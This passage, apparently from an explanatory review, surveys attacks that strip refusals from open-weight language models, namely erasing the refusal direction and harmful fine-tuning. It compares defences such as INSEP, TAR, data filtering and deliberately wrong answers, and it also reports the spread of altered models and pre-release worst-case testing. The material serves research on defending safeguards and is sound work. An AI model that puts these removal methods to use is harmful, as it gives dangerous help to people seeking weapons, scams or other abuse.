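Truong edits the weights that write the refusal signal to write a random substitute instead, then adjusts later layers to read the substitute correctly. The paper measures success with a refusal score, where higher values mean a stronger tendency to refuse. After the refusal direction was erased, the score was 7.8 for the protected Llama 3 8B and 5.7 for the original. For Gemma 2 9B, it was −1.3 with protection and −16.0 without. The defence did little damage to Llama's performance, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes adding large signals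 along other directions when a request is harmful, so that the attacker mistakes these decoys for the refusal direction and erases them.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model itself to make the two kinds of request hard to tell apart along the direction an attacker would compute. They measure how separate the two groups are with

d = (h − b)² / (V_h + V_b)

Here h and b are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and V_h and V_b are the variances, which measure the spread within each group. If h = 5, b = 1 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 lowers d to 0.08. Shrinking all the activations doesn't lower d, because halving them divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

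Training only to lower d could destroy refusal along with the signal, so INSEP also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Refusal can survive even when the averages coincide. Suppose half of harmful requests lie at −2 along some direction and half at 2, while harmless ones lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so their difference does not reveal the direction, but a later layer could still trigger refusal of requests far from 0. An attacker who found that direction in another way could still erase it. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the protected model by numerical optimisation, which is how Wollschläger and colleagues found theirs.

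### A comparison on eight models

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest test of these defences so far. They applied INSEP and six earlier defences to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then attacked each version in five ways. Four attacks edited the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth supplied the opening of a compliant answer.

A broken model can look safe in such a test because it gives no useful answers to anyone. The researchers therefore combined several measurements:

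composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × ability kept

Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, directness is the share of answers that address the question, and the ability kept is the share of the original MMLU accuracy that the model retains, capped at 1. A version with a harm score of 0.1, a lowest behaviour score of 0.9 and 98% of its ability would get (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.79, and a model that refused everything would get 0.

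The table gives the average composite over the models and three details for Qwen 2.5 7B. AMRA is Truong's method.

| Version | Average composite | Harm after basic erasure (Qwen) | Harm under the most effective attack (Qwen) | Directness (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.995 |
| ART | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.966 |
| No added defence | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.987 |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.988 |
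| AMRA | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.527 |

AMRA's low harm scores are weak evidence of protection, because nearly half of the protected model's answers failed to address the question. With ReFAT, Qwen kept answering normally but lost its refusals almost as easily as before. ReFAT scored below the unprotected version on five of the eight models.

This poor result for ReFAT doesn't refute Yu and colleagues' findings, because Brugere and colleagues retrained it with its published settings, which Yu and colleagues had chosen for three other models. The only close match between the two sets of models is Mistral 7B, in different versions, and there ReFAT did improve on the unprotected model. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings, most of the defences they retuned improved, by up to 0.32 on the composite. The best rival then reached 0.763 on Qwen, still below INSEP's 0.864. A defence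 that works on a few models may therefore need retuning and retesting on each new one.

INSEP's lead also deserves some caution because its inventors designed the test. INSEP was trained against supplied openings, one of the five attacks, and none of its rivals were. The attackers' requests also largely overlapped with its training data, although its inventors report that it held up against an attacker who used separate requests. They did not test extended refusals or fine-tuning attacks, and an attacker whom INSEP stopped might still succeed by fine-tuning.

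### Resisting further fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) addresses fine-tuning attacks with a method called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model would keep its safeguards after such an attack. The paper claims TAR was the first method to withstand its rigorous tests.

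Kuo and colleagues asked whether TAR also stops an attacker who doesn't fine-tune. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning attacks succeeded on 50% of harmful requests with TAR, compared with 77% without it. Their results for erasure are hard to interpret because they report success rates of 26% with TAR and 85% without it in one comparison, but 83% and 99% in another on the same benchmark. Differences in training may explain why the two comparisons disagree. On a second benchmark, they report both 33% and 77% for what they describe as the same attack on TAR.

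These figures all overstate what a single altered model would do, because the researchers tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. When they chose one variant in advance, its success rate with TAR on the first benchmark was only 6%. That lower rate counts in favour of TAR only if the attacker tries just one variant, and someone who has the weights has no reason to stop at one.

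TAR's drawback is clearer. It lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 47.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Few developers would accept that loss in a model they wanted people to use.

Combining TAR and ART helped somewhat, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and erasure on 67%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing harmful knowledge from the model, because attackers could recover any that remains.

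### Removing the ability behind refusal

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) proposes keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model in the most direct way, by filtering it from the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model never learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals doesn't reveal the answer.

An attacker can still fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material, but this takes far more work than getting a model to stop refusing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls stringent filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and cites work in which undoing it took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to make Llama 2 comply with most harmful requests. The attacker also has to find the missing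 material, which is harder when it is rare or secret.

The same paper tests filtering in protein models. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with up to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging, though viral proteins are easier to label than the dangerous material in a general training set.

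In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by repeatedly adjusting a model, while it trained on filtered text, to become worse at predicting the unwanted material. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text in fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. More suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved with size. It is not yet known whether the advantage over filtering alone holds in models hundreds of times larger.

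Filtering has drawbacks that defences of refusal avoid. Before the most expensive stage of training, a developer has to decide what the model shouldn't know, and much of that knowledge also has good uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that such dual-use information is hard to filter well, but argues that filtering is the safer option while defences added after pretraining remain weak. For closed models, it suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. This doesn't work for open weights, because a trusted user can share the full version.

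A model without dangerous knowledge may also fail to recognise danger. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago says filtering could leave models "naive" about malicious use (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times). If so, a filtered model might help with a harmful project whose individual steps look innocent. A user can also paste the missing information into a request.

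Filtering is also unsuitable for preventing many kinds of harm. Writing a convincing scam message or a hateful speech requires little knowledge beyond what an ordinary model has, and a developer can't filter out persuasion or emotional language without ruining the model. Safety therefore depends on the model refusing such requests, so only defences that protect refusal apply.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) leaves the knowledge in place and assumes that attackers will remove refusal, but trains the model to give incorrect answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests once they do. Seven of the eight models tested met the paper's criteria. However, an incorrect chemical procedure may injure the person who follows it, and the paper cautions that safe use would need closer supervision of the false answers than it demonstrates.

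### Protecting a model that the developer steers

Protecting refusal is easier for a developer who steers a hosted model, because attackers can't change the weights or the vector. The developer can choose a vector that does less damage. Li and Kasneci removed the harmful component from a finished vector, but a developer can also compute the vector from different data. Xiong and colleagues tried this with STEER-BIND, which computes a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful requests. They report that it preserved the benefits on harmless requests and left the model less vulnerable than the ordinary compliance vector did, both with and without jailbreak prompts, though they call the study preliminary.

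They also recommend testing the steered model before release, and again after any change to the vector, its strength or where the developer adds it. The tests should compare the model with and without steering and include automated jailbreak attacks, because plainly worded requests can miss the damage, as they did with Goyal and Daumé's models.

Training a model to detect steering may not help it resist. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. But on 100 harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 32B, the only model given this safety test, complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often under steering than it had before the training. Even without steering, it complied with 23% of the requests, compared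 with 1% before. The training examples had nothing to do with harmful requests, so this looks like the known tendency of fine-tuning to weaken refusal. The result is a good reason to retest refusal after adding any new safeguard by fine-tuning.

### The spread of altered models

The defences have not yet made a clear difference to released models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from newer open-weight models than from their predecessors.

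Altered models have become much easier to find. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, gives a figure of over 6,000 models on one hosting site with refusal removed by erasure, up from about 600 in 2024. They now outnumber the site's models altered by other methods, according to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The developer of one tool for altering models told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These are the developer's own figures, and one person or automated system can download a model many times. Many of the uploads may also be versions of the same popular model, so their number may overstate the variety available.

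This growth bears on Arditi and colleagues' 2024 argument that erasure didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning was already available. The argument still holds for skilled attackers, who gain mainly convenience, but it is weaker for everyone else. Ethayarajh told the Financial Times that removing safeguards used to take a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average one. Reporters at the newspaper removed a Llama 3.3 model's refusals in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. People who download an already altered model don't need to remove the refusals themselves.

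It is unclear how much of the increase is due to erasure. People can share fine-tuned models just as easily, and might have made thousands more of them if erasure had never appeared. The number of open-weight models and users has also grown since 2024. But erasure now takes very little skill, so it probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

There is far less evidence about the harm altered models do than about their availability. The models run on people's own computers, where nobody can monitor them. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a participant in a cybercrime forum who recommended a tool for altering models to someone planning scam calls. Such cases show that some people with bad intentions are interested in these models, but not how often the models help them do something they couldn't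 have done otherwise.

### Testing before release

Developers who can't count on refusal surviving can judge a model by what it could do without refusal. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level in these fields. They may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

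OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the decision depended on whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to the "High" level and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The company's safety group concluded that even strong fine-tuning didn't bring it to that level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

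This is a harder test than erasing a direction because fine-tuning can add ability as well as remove refusal. But it covers only two fields and provides little evidence about fraud or harassment, where a model can do harm without exceptional ability. The comparison with existing open models can also miss a large increase that builds up over many releases, if every developer may add a little to what is already available.

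Other developers have disclosed less about such tests. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates its own models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' abilities and withholds any model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient protection. Neither account makes clear whether the company removes refusal before testing.

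In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models, after which Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, called their ready availability frightening. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report* recommends that developers evaluate potential harm before release, and notes that hosting sites can restrict models made specifically for harmful purposes. It also says that legitimate and malicious uses can be difficult to tell apart once weights are public. Such restrictions would make altered models harder for casual users to find but would do less to stop determined users. The developer of one tool is already working to keep the tool available if sites take such models down.

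### The case for open weights

Kuo and colleagues, who set out to break the defences of open models, also list the benefits of such models. People can adapt them to their own needs and run them without sending private data to a company, and researchers can study them freely. Nearly everything known about refusal directions comes from that kind of research. Outsiders could not have found the weakness or tested any of the defences against it without access to the weights.

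Models without refusal also have legitimate uses. Security researchers use them, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plans. The developer of the tool mentioned above argues more broadly that a handful of companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will entrench their power. This concern is serious, but it supports access to capable models more strongly than it supports removing every refusal. Someone can want open weights for a hospital or a small business and still hope that the model won't explain how to make a nerve agent.

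Closed models don't fully prevent misuse either. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards. A fair estimate of the danger added by open weights would therefore exclude any help an attacker could get from a jailbroken closed model, a search engine or an older open model that is already on thousands of computers. For many harmful requests, the added danger may be small.

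The risk from removing refusals may not stay small, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. An ability that worries developers today could soon be available without refusals. The delay gives companies time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have a comparable model. It helps less with threats that nobody can defend against within a few months, such as a new biological weapon. The argument for filtering training data or withholding a particular model's weights is strongest for these threats.
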